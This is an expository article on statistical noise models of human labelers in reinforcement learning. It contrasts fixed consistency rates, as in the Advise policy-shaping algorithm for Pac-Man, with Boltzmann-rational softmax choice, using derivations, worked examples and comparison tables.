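# Noise models of human labelers: fixed consistency rates and Boltzmann rationality

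## What it means to model a labeler's errors

A noise model of a human labeler is a formula for how often a person's judgements will be wrong, and on which questions. Anyone who trains a machine on human judgements needs such a formula, because how much weight to give an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong. In one common formula, a labeler errs at the same rate on every question, while in the main alternative, errors are common on close calls and rare on obvious ones.

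In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers play the video game Pac-Man for five minutes and then watch recordings of the game. After each move Pac-Man paused briefly, and the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or do nothing. The presses later guided a program that was learning to play. Some presses in a session like this will be mistakes, and these are the errors to be modeled. A volunteer may misread where the ghost is heading, or may see what happened correctly but hit the wrong key.

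### States, actions and values

The program is a reinforcement-learning agent, which means it learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most points. At each moment the game is in some *state*, which consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and heading, and the food still on the board. The agent takes an *action* (up, down, left or right) and receives a *reward*. It gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and another 500 for clearing the board, and it loses 1 point at each time step and 500 for meeting the ghost. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

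The reward for a single step is a poor measure of how good the step was, because a move that loses a point now may lead to the 500 later. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward to expect from taking that action and then playing as well as possible, usually with later rewards counted slightly less. An *optimal action* is one with the highest Q-value in its state, and a state can have several. The *value gap*, g, is the difference in value between two options.

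Suppose one pellet remains, in the square to Pac-Man's right, and the ghost is in the square above him. For simplicity, assume the ghost stays put and later rewards are not discounted. Moving right costs 1 point and earns 510, so its Q-value is 509. Moving left adds two steps, one out and one back, so its Q-value is 507. Moving up ends the game, with a Q-value of −501. Left and up are both wrong, but left is only 2 points worse than right, while up is 1,010 points worse. The two models differ on whether a labeler is equally likely to make either mistake.

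### Labels, comparisons and choices

When labelers press "c" or "b", they label a single action right or wrong without being shown an alternative. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that people can give such labels without being good at the task. In some tasks, though, a single action is hard to judge, for example when a simulated robot's body is very different from a human's. Researchers then tend to ask for a comparison, in which the labeler watches two short clips and picks the better one.

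Training language models on human preferences also usually relies on comparisons. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The datum consists only of the person's preference for the second answer.

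The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on how many options the labeler chooses among. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites a language-model project whose researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices. That rate would be only slightly better than chance with two options, where random answers agree 50% of the time, but it is well above the 25% expected with four.

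Labelling an action and comparing it with another are different judgments. In the Pac-Man example, a step to the left would win a comparison against a step into the ghost, but it would still deserve the label "wrong" because a better move was available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) nonetheless models both kinds of feedback as choices. It treats disapproval as choosing the behaviour the person had expected instead.

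### Why the same labels support different conclusions

Suppose a learner receives ten labels for one action in one state, seven "right" and three "wrong". The action is either optimal or not, so labelers who never erred would have given ten identical labels. Either three or seven of these labels must be mistakes, and how likely the learner should consider each possibility depends on the error rate it assumes.

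With that assumption, we can use Bayes' rule to compute how probable a hypothesis is given the labels. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before we see the labels; we set it to one half for "this action is optimal". The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed labels if the hypothesis is true. We multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

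Suppose an action has a 0.5 probability of being optimal before it receives seven "right" labels and three "wrong" ones, and each label is independently correct with probability 0.8. If the action is optimal, the seven "right" labels are correct and the three "wrong" ones are not, which has probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.0017. If the action is not optimal, the same labels have probability 0.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 0.0000066. The labels are therefore 256 times more likely if the action is optimal, which raises the probability that it is optimal from 0.5 to 0.996. If each label is correct with probability 0.55, the same ten labels raise it only to 0.69. At 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5. At 0.3, the labeler is wrong more often than right, so the seven "right" labels are evidence against the action and the probability falls to 0.03.

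An agent that overestimates a labeler's accuracy will settle on an action after a few lucky or careless presses, while one that underestimates it will disregard good advice.

### The two models

In the fixed-consistency model, a label agrees with whether the action is optimal with the same probability C, the consistency rate, whatever the action:

P(label is correct) = C

In the Boltzmann model, a labeler chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, multiplied by a rationality coefficient β:

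P(option i) = exp(β × value of i) / sum over all options j of exp(β × value of j)

The right-hand side is known as a softmax. At β = 0 the labeler answers at random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)), or σ(βg) for short. Only the product of β and the value gap matters:

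| βg | Probability of choosing the better option, Boltzmann model | Probability of a correct answer at a constant 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.8 |

The two columns are equal when βg is about 1.39. The Boltzmann labeler is less accurate than the constant one below that point and more accurate above it. If β is 0.5 per point in the Pac-Man example, then βg is 1 for right against left, and the Boltzmann labeler prefers the better move 73% of the time. For right against the ghost, βg is 505, and its chance of error is practically zero. A labeler with a constant accuracy of 0.8 errs 20% of the time in both cases.

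Changes in β do not affect all pairs equally. In a worked example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving β lowers the labeler's accuracy on one pair from 90% to 75%. Accuracy on a pair with a much larger reward gap would hardly change.

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the fixed consistency rate for Pac-Man. It assumes that the person knows the right answer and that noise enters on the way from the person to the agent. The constant was meant to capture something like a slip of the finger, which seems a more plausible reason than bad judgement for approving of walking into a ghost one time in five. For language-model data, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly separates the labeler's own Bradley–Terry choice from later corruption by outside causes such as distraction, but it lets the chance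 of a flip depend on the content.

The same person can make both kinds of error, and some formulas combine them. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) starts from the probability p of a preference and then reverses the recorded answer at a fixed flip rate ε, which gives ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε at 0.1, the Boltzmann column of the table would run from 0.52 to 0.89 instead of from 0.525 to 0.993. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an older variant, in which the labeler follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. This caps accuracy on two-way comparisons at 95%, however obvious the answer.

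The Boltzmann model gives the seven-to-three record another interpretation. Suppose the record comes from ten comparisons between two moves whose values are known to differ by very little, so that βg is 0.1, but nobody knows which move is better. Starting from even odds, the record raises the probability that the move with seven votes is better to just 0.60, compared with 0.996 for the constant-accuracy labeler in the table. Unlike a constant error rate, which can indicate only which move is better, the Boltzmann model can also estimate the size of the gap when it is unknown, since a 70% share of the votes corresponds to a βg of about 0.85.

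### Where the models come from

Value-dependent error is the older idea and comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that one person, given the same two weights or samples of handwriting on different occasions, may rank them differently. He concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value. When two objects are close in value, their impressions overlap and the worse one is often judged better. In his later *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, he explained that if A is only slightly better than B, only a slight majority of judgements will favour A.

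Thurstone used the bell curve for the fluctuations. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, and Duncan Luce in 1959, arrived at the formulas behind the softmax. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone and Luce, among others, to build a practical model of how people choose among discrete alternatives. Economists call this model the multinomial logit, and it uses the same formula as the softmax. The formula has also become the default in machine learning. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it as the most common way to model human feedback, and defends the practice by arguing that people do make more mistakes when two rewards are close.

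Constant error has a more scattered history. Economists who analyse choice experiments sometimes allow for a "tremble", a fixed chance that a person ignores the options and picks at random. Researchers who pool judgements from many online workers needed something similar, because some workers are careless and a few are malicious. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Crowd-BT, which gives each worker a fixed probability of reporting the answer that fits the items' scores. The paper compares it with a Bradley–Terry model in which each worker has a separate β, which is negative for a worker who reliably prefers the worse item.

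Griffith and colleagues introduced the constant C to interactive reinforcement learning, where a person guides an agent while it learns. Earlier systems had mostly converted "right" and "wrong" into rewards such as +1 and −1, so the designer had to guess how large the numbers should be. Griffith and colleagues instead treated a label as a statement about which action is optimal, with C as the probability that the statement is true.

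### Where the models disagree

The two models differ most clearly on *near-ties*, pairs whose value gap is small compared with 1/β. If C is a constant 0.8, the labeler spots a one-point advantage as reliably as a thousand-point one. Under the Boltzmann model, the labeler's choice in a near-tie is almost random. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests its method under both kinds of noise and calls noise concentrated on close pairs the more realistic.

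States with several optimal actions raise a different difficulty. If the last pellet lies diagonally from Pac-Man, going up first and going right first are equally good. Griffith and colleagues' main formula assumes that the labeler has only one optimal action in mind. To make their simulated games fit this assumption, they subtracted 10 points from every additional optimal action, so that one was always strictly best. A real volunteer might approve of both moves, or only of the one they would have made. The Boltzmann model needs no such adjustment for comparisons, because it gives options of equal value even odds of being chosen.

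*Systematic bias*, error that points the same way each time, threatens both. The calculation with ten labels treated them as independent, so mistakes would average out as more labels came in. Cederborg and colleagues concede that this is an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a robot-control case in which the agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the labelers' camera angle. More labels from the same camera would have increased the agent's confidence without correcting the error.

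C and β must also be either assumed or estimated. Cederborg and colleagues assume that C is 0.7. Estimating C from labels alone is difficult because a record that fits a labeler who reverses 10% of answers fits equally well if every preference is turned around and 90% of the answers are reversed. This is why *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* treats the flip rate as identifiable (fixed by the data in principle) only below one half. Doubling β and halving every value leaves each probability in the Boltzmann model unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful labeler facing small differences in value from a careless one facing large differences. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the experimenter already knows the values.

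## The fixed-consistency model and its derivation

Griffith and colleagues built the fixed consistency rate into an algorithm called Advise, which converts a record of "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability for each action. They assumed that the labeler knows the right answer and that each label reaches the agent intact with probability C, strictly between 0 and 1, and is otherwise reversed, independently of the other labels. A label always refers to the action the agent has just performed, so a label given a moment too late is another source of error.

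The person may also stay silent. Griffith and colleagues write L for the probability that an action gets a label, but L appears in none of their formulas for the labels, so silence doesn't change what the agent believes.

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024), a later method for learning from unreliable approval and disapproval, makes much the same assumptions, namely that noise flips every label with equal probability, that the learner knows that probability, and that each action in each state has one correct label.

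### From labels to a probability

Suppose one action in one state has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the "right" labels are the intact ones, and the probability of the record is

N × C^u × (1 − C)^v

where N is the number of orders in which the labels could have arrived. If the action is not optimal, the "wrong" labels are the intact ones, and the probability is

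N × (1 − C)^u × C^v

Griffith and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is optimal is then the first expression divided by the sum of the two. N cancels, and so does a factor of C^v × (1 − C)^v, which leaves only the net label count, d = u − v:

P(optimal) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8 and d = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985.

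The earlier record of seven "right" and three "wrong" labels has d = 4, so it gives the same 0.996 as four "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. The disputed record is equally strong evidence under a fixed C because one "right" and one "wrong" label together have probability C × (1 − C) whether or not the action is optimal, so the pair carries no information.

The pattern is clearer in odds. Dividing P(optimal) by 1 − P(optimal) gives (C/(1 − C))^d, and taking logarithms gives

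log-odds = d × ln(C/(1 − C))

Every net label therefore adds the same weight, w = ln(C/(1 − C)), to the log-odds.

| C | Weight of one label, w | Net labels needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 |

The equal priors also affect the computed probability that an action is good. Cederborg and colleagues note that these priors amount to a belief that any action is good with probability 0.5 before anyone has commented on it. With four possible moves, the agent would expect two of them to be optimal. An agent that expected only one would start from 1/4, and three net positive labels at C = 0.8 would raise the probability to 0.955 instead of 0.985.

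### Exactly one optimal action

The formula above judges each action by its own labels and leaves open how many actions are optimal. Advise itself uses a different formula, which assumes that the labeler has exactly one optimal action in mind. There is now one hypothesis per action, and all of them start out equally likely. If action a is the optimal one, an intact label on a is "right" and an intact label on any other action is "wrong". Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels in the state and cancelling common factors gives

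P(a is the optimal action) ∝ C^(d of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d over the other actions)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

This expression is a softmax in disguise. Let D be the sum of the net counts over all the actions, including a. The exponent of (1 − C) is then D minus the count of a, and the expression becomes (1 − C)^D × (C/(1 − C))^(d of a). The factor (1 − C)^D is the same for every action and disappears in the rescaling, leaving

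P(a is the optimal action) = exp(w × d of a) / sum over all actions b of exp(w × d of b)

with w = ln(C/(1 − C)) as before. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule in nearly this form, as C^d × (1 − C)^(−d).

The two formulas can disagree sharply about the same labels. Here C is 0.8:

| Move | Net label count | P(optimal), each action judged alone | P(optimal), exactly one optimal action |
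|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0.985 | 0.927 |
| Left | 1 | 0.800 | 0.058 |
| Down | 0 | 0.500 | 0.014 |
| Up | −2 | 0.059 | 0.001 |

Left has one net approval, so it is probably optimal when judged alone. If only one move can be optimal, the stronger support for right makes left less likely to be that move. When a reviewer called this assumption too strong, Griffith and colleagues replied that it lets the agent learn more from each label, because approval of one action also counts as evidence against the others. The assumption slows learning where several moves are optimal.

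The one-optimum formula is consistent with the independence assumed just before it, because both it and the formula that judges each action separately treat the labels as independent given the true set of optimal actions. The formulas differ in their priors. With four actions, there are 16 possible sets of optimal actions, counting the empty set. Judging each action separately treats all 16 as equally likely, while the one-optimum formula allows only the four sets that contain a single action.

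This softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann model, but it gives the learner's belief about which action is best and uses label counts rather than action values. The Boltzmann model gives the probability of a labeler's choice when the values are known. An optimal action that receives n labels has a net count of (2C − 1)n on average, whether it beats the alternatives by 2 points or by 1,010. At C = 0.8, that is 6 after ten labels and 60 after a hundred. The count measures the amount of evidence, so it keeps growing with more labels while the action's value stays the same.

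### Combining the labels with the agent's own experience

The agent also learns from rewards. In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, it represents its uncertainty about each Q-value with a normal distribution and estimates how often each action would have the highest value if it drew from these distributions. These frequencies form the agent's own policy. Advise multiplies each action's probability under this policy by its probability from the labels, then rescales the products to sum to one.

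Suppose experience so far assigns probability 0.7 to moving left and 0.1 to each of the other three moves. The only labels are on the move to the right, and C is 0.8. One net "right" label raises that move's probability from 0.1 to 0.31, still below the 0.54 for moving left. Three net "right" labels raise it to 0.88.

For this step Griffith and colleagues cite *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note on classifying stars and quasars. It shows that two probability estimates for the same hypothesis can be combined by multiplying them and dividing by the prior, which would otherwise be counted twice. With equal priors, the division makes no difference after rescaling. The rule requires the two sources of data to be independent given whether the hypothesis is true. This assumption is reasonable under a fixed C, since a label then depends only on whether the action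 is optimal. It would fail for a labeler who errs mostly when actions have similar values, because the size of the value gap would then influence both the labels and the rewards.

Cederborg and colleagues instead multiply the agent's policy by the formula that judges each action alone. With this formula, approval can at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled one, because an unlabelled action has a P(optimal) of 0.5 and no action can exceed 1. In the example, three net labels raise the move to the right from 0.1 to only 0.18. Disapproval, however, can push an action's weight as close to zero as one likes. This asymmetry makes sense if several moves may be optimal, since praise for going right is then not evidence against going left.

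One reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already account for reliability, because when C is near 1/2, the probabilities from the labels are nearly equal and the product is nearly the agent's own policy. That is correct as long as both sets of probabilities accurately reflect the uncertainty. But the agent's learning method tended to become certain too quickly, and Griffith and colleagues had to tune an extra parameter by hand to keep it exploring.

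### Are the counts values after all?

Griffith and colleagues presented Advise as a way to use feedback without turning it into rewards or values. The reviewer who objected to the multiplication argued that counting the labels essentially converts them to values. Griffith and colleagues accepted that the count is a value in the sense that it yields a probability of taking an action, but replied that it is not a utility in the usual reinforcement-learning sense and never interacts directly with the values inside the learning algorithm.

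Later surveys classify Advise differently. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists it among methods that treat human feedback as reward. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) groups it with methods that convert feedback into categories instead of a number, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as guidance that acts on the policy.

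The arithmetic partly supports the reviewer. Suppose the agent explores by choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how much it experiments. Multiplying by the softmax over counts makes the probabilities proportional to exp((Q + T × w × d)/T). The agent would choose the same way if each net label were worth T × w extra points. With T = 1.5 and C = 0.7, the settings Cederborg and colleagues used, a label would be worth about 1.3 points.

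Still, these points are not rewards. Q-learning passes a reward back to the states that led to it, so a reward for one move also changes the value of earlier moves. A label in Advise affects only the choice in the state where the labeler gave it. C and T, rather than a designer's guess, also determine how many points a label counts for. On balance, the paper's distinction holds up, though "evidence" would be a better word than "value" for what d measures.

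### How the value of C changes the result

The weight w is zero at C = 1/2 and negative below it. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* that a labeler who is right 20% of the time is therefore as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the learner knows which is which. They extend the formula to several labelers by multiplying their probabilities, which amounts to adding their net counts, each multiplied by that labeler's weight. For labelers with consistency rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85, so a "wrong" from the fourth labeler is stronger evidence for an action than a "right" from the third.

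As C approaches 1, the weight grows without limit. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles it, so a small error in the assumed C matters a good deal for careful labelers. At exactly 1, a single label would settle the question, and a record with both kinds of label on one action would be impossible under either hypothesis. The formula still returns complete certainty for seven "right" labels against three "wrong" ones, because the cancelling step in its derivation assumes that C is less than 1.

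The action with the highest net count is the one the labels favour most, whatever value above 1/2 the agent assumes for C. The assumed value determines how confident the agent is and how readily it overrides its own experience. If the true C is also above 1/2 and the labels are independent, enough labels will identify the optimal action even if the assumed value is wrong. After 100 labels at C = 0.8, an optimal action's net count averages 60 with a standard deviation of 8, so a negative total is practically impossible.

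### A version for neural networks

Counting requires the same state to come up repeatedly. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so nearly every state it reaches has no labels, and the formula gives 0.5. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) replaces the table of counts with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs, for each action, an estimate y of the probability that the action is optimal. The outputs are separate, so several actions can be optimal at once.

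Whether the action is in fact optimal is a *hidden variable*, something that influences the labels but that the learner never observes. Averaging over its two possible values gives the probability of each label:

P("right") = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

P("wrong") = y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C

Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of these probabilities. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer paper by the same three authors, shows that this loss becomes the standard loss for yes/no classification as C approaches 1, and the same loss with all labels reversed as C approaches 0. The paper adds that training with this loss matches the original method when states are discrete.

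The match holds for the probability of a label when the action is known to be optimal or known not to be, but not for the fitted value of y. If one action in one state has seven "right" labels and three "wrong" ones, and C is 0.8, the loss is lowest where P("right") equals 0.7, which means y = 0.83. The count formula gives 0.996 because it is based on one fixed truth behind all ten labels, whereas under the loss the truth can vary from label to label. With a single "right" label, the fitted value is too high instead, because minimizing the loss moves y towards 1 while the count formula gives 0.8. Wei and colleagues guard against overconfidence by averaging several outputs for each action and by shrinking the estimates towards 0.5 as training goes on.

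The loss comes from *Learning to Label Aerial Images from Noisy Data* (Mnih and Hinton, 2012), which trained a network to find roads in aerial photographs using maps that omitted some roads. The paper showed that such a loss pulls the network's output towards the probability that the true label is positive, given the recorded label and the network's current estimate. Suppose y is 0.99, C is 0.8 and the recorded label is negative. An ordinary loss would pull the output towards 0, but the noise-aware loss pulls it only towards 0.96, because the label is probably mistaken.

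Mnih and Hinton also used separate error rates for the two kinds of mistake, since maps omit real roads far more often than they invent them. A single C cannot represent a labeler who lets bad moves pass but rarely criticises good ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the noise model beyond human labelers, treating an AI judge of whether a computer task is complete as a noisy yes/no channel.

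### What the model leaves out

Since C is the same however bad the mistake, a wrong approval carries the same weight for every move. At C = 0.8, the one-optimum formula multiplies the odds of the approved move by four, whether it is a harmless detour or a step into the ghost. The agent can learn only from its own experience that stepping into the ghost is far worse.

The model also doesn't account for the difficulty of the state. Suppose a labeler is right 95% of the time in half the states and 65% of the time in the rest. The average is 0.8, and an agent that uses it gives every label a weight of 1.39. The correct weights would be 2.94 in the easy states and 0.62 in the hard ones, so the agent gives labels too little weight in the easy states and too much in the hard ones. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states, which could reveal a labeler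 who is unreliable only in certain situations, but they leave this to future work.

Repeated labels may also share a cause. Bailer-Jones and Smith give the example of two students who sit different exams the morning after a late rugby match. If we don't know whether they went to the match, learning that one did poorly makes it more likely that the other did too. A labeler's repeated mistakes about one move are linked in the same way. A reviewer of the 2013 paper raised a case in which the labeler changes the feedback on purpose. An animal trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain and later withholds that reward. Griffith and colleagues answered that such labels would still guide the agent's exploration while it learned the real values from rewards.

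Treating repeated labels as independent can greatly inflate confidence. Suppose a labeler misjudges a given move with probability 0.2 and then always repeats the first verdict. Ten "right" labels from this person provide no more evidence than one, so the probability that the move is optimal is 0.8. The formula gives 0.999999 because it is derived for independent labels.

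## The Boltzmann model for choices and for labels

With a fixed consistency rate, only one fact about an action matters, namely whether it is optimal. The Boltzmann model needs the values of all the options. If vᵢ is the value of option i, the softmax introduced earlier is

P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ)

With two options this is σ(βg), so the odds in favour of the better one are exp(βg). The log-odds are βg, so each extra point of value adds β to them.

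The values can be assigned to single actions or to longer stretches of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues mainly use the total reward of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and mention Q-values of single actions as a variant.

Plenty of other curves also start at one half and rise with the gap. Two lines of argument single out the softmax.

### Fluctuating impressions

Suppose a labeler always picks the option that seems best at that moment, but misjudges each option's value by a random amount. In the version Kaufmann and colleagues describe, option i seems to be worth βvᵢ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent. The labeler's choice probabilities follow the softmax if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

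The derivation is short. Write S for the sum of exp(βvⱼ) over all the options.

1. The probability density of option i's impression at x is exp(βvᵢ) × exp(−x) × exp(−exp(βvᵢ) × exp(−x)).
2. Each other option j seems worse than x with probability exp(−exp(βvⱼ) × exp(−x)).
3. Multiplying these together gives exp(βvᵢ) × exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)), the density for option i winning with an impression of exactly x.
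4. Integrating over all x gives exp(βvᵢ)/S, which is the softmax.

In units of value, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. In the earlier Pac-Man example, β is 0.5 per point, so the standard deviation is about 2.6 points, which is more than the difference in value between moving right and moving left.

The usual justification for Gumbel errors is Luce's 1959 condition that the odds between two options should not change when other options are added or removed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that this condition implies that each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight, but it does not imply that the weight equals exp(βv).

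Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, takes that step by requiring the odds between two options to be a function ψ of only their difference in value. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in value between a and b and between b and c. The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd). Pitis also cites Yellott (1977), who showed that if the errors are independent and share one distribution, and there are at least three options, Luce's condition holds only for Gumbel errors.

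Both results require at least three options, but most preference data come from pairs. Pitis points out that with two options, any function that rises with the gap satisfies the condition, so Thurstone's bell curve is just as admissible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that marketing researchers widely use models with randomly perturbed values. The choice between Thurstone's model and Boltzmann's hardly matters over most of the range. With equally large errors, the better option wins 71% of the time under Thurstone's model and 73% under Boltzmann's when βg is 1. At a βg of 10, however, a Boltzmann labeler errs once in 22,000 comparisons and a Thurstone labeler less than once in 50 million. No real person is that careful, so on obvious questions slips of attention will far outweigh the difference between the two curves.

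Luce's condition is also doubtful as a description of people. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A softmax over the eleven puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases and 9% on the other answer, although the real choice is between two ideas. The Boltzmann model satisfies the condition, although *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists it among those the model violates. Pitis avoids the question of whether people satisfy it by using the axioms to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose.

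### A limited shortfall

Jeon and colleagues derive the softmax differently, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by s points on average. Many sets of probabilities fit that description. Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, arguing that any other would add a further assumption about the person.

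The problem is then to maximise −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to two constraints: the average value Σ pᵢvᵢ must equal the best value minus s, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attach a multiplier β to the first constraint and μ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 + βvᵢ + μ = 0

so pᵢ is proportional to exp(βvᵢ). Here β is a consequence of s. As the shortfall approaches zero, β goes to infinity. A shortfall equal to the average loss from picking at random gives β = 0, and larger ones make β negative, until the person always picks the worst option. (The largest shortfall is the best value minus the worst; the paper prints the two in the opposite order.)

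In a choice between right and left in the Pac-Man example, a person with a β of 0.5 chooses the worse move 27% of the time and loses 2 points each time, an average shortfall of 0.54 points per choice. If the average shortfall stays at 0.54 but the choice is between right and the ghost, the person steps into the ghost about once in 1,900 choices, and β is 0.0075. A constant shortfall therefore does not imply a constant β. Learning systems normally carry the same β over from one set of options to another, but the derivation gives no reason to do this, because it supports the softmax only within a single set.

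Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent is too strong, because their constraint applies only to the average value of the choices. Someone who accepts anything worth at least 6 would choose options worth 10 and 6 equally often, and would never take one worth 5. A softmax cannot reproduce this behavior, because it would have to give equal probability to two options that differ by 4 while ruling out an option that is worse by only 1.

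*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, derives the same formula by assuming that thinking takes energy. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in this account, a person starts out indifferent between the actions, and β measures the energy available for finding out which are good. If so, a hurried labeler should have a lower β than the same labeler with time to spare.

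These derivations show what one would have to assume about labelers to expect a softmax. Whether labelers meet those assumptions is "essentially an empirical question", according to *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023).

### What a label is compared with

The Boltzmann model describes choices among options. A volunteer who presses "c" or "b" after one of Pac-Man's moves is choosing between two buttons, which have no Q-values. *FRESH* (2020), a method for learning from such labels, treats a label as an assessment of the action relative to the state in which it was taken, so the right move is still right even in a hopeless position. This interpretation doesn't specify what the action must be better than.

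One possibility is a reference value:

P("right") = σ(β × (value of the action − reference value))

The best achievable value is a bad reference, even though "right" is supposed to mean optimal. An optimal action exactly matches this reference, so the labeler approves of it with probability σ(0) = 1/2, however large β is, and approves of suboptimal actions even less often.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a similar formula but avoids the problem. It applies a logistic function to *regret*, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best achievable. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a short stretch of behaviour is the value of the state where it starts, minus the rewards collected, minus the value of the state where it ends. The problem doesn't arise because the paper compares the regrets of two stretches, and if both are flawless,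 the model should give even odds.

Setting the reference slightly below the best value repairs the formula for single labels. With a margin of m points, a labeler approves of each optimal action with probability σ(βm), no matter how many there are. The margin must be smaller than the gap between the best actions and the next best, or the labeler will usually approve of the next best too. It is also another unknown to estimate.

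Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, use the softmax itself as the probability that an action is labelled "good", and one minus that as the probability of "bad". A person watches a robot's trajectory and cuts it into good and bad stretches, and every step in a stretch becomes a labelled action. The formula works well if one action is far better than the rest. If four actions are equally good, each gets "good" with probability 1/4, again whatever the value of β, so even a perfectly careful labeler would label optimal actions "bad" three times out of four. Cui and Niekum say that a state can have several optimal actions and that the expert should label all of them good. Their formula contradicts this because it makes the probabilities of "good" add up to 1 across the actions, much as Griffith and colleagues' main formula allows only one optimal action per state.

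Jeon and colleagues compare the observed behaviour with what the person expected to see:

P("right") = σ(β × (value of the observed behaviour − value of the expected behaviour))

They propose this because studies have found that people reward and punish an agent relative to what they expected it to do. They cite Griffith and colleagues' paper as an example of such feedback, so the formula is a different interpretation of the same button presses. If Pac-Man goes right, a person who expected him to go left would approve 73% of the time, and a person who expected him to go right would approve only half the time. When people expect the best move, this formula becomes the first one and has the same flaw. When they expect little, they approve of bad moves. For example, someone who was sure Pac-Man would run into the ghost will nearly always approve of a step to the left, even though right was better.

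The table gives the probability of approval under each formula, with β at 0.5 per point. Right is the best move, left is 2 points worse, and a wall blocks the move down. The last column is for a different state, where four moves are equally good.

| How the labeler decides | Right | Left | Each of four equally good moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with the best value | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Compares with 1 point below the best value | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
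| Uses the softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Compares with expected behaviour (left, or one of the four) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Has a fixed consistency rate of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Only the fixed rate and the formula with a margin treat every optimal action as probably right. For yes/no labels, "the Boltzmann model" is a family of models, so a paper that uses one has to specify the comparison.

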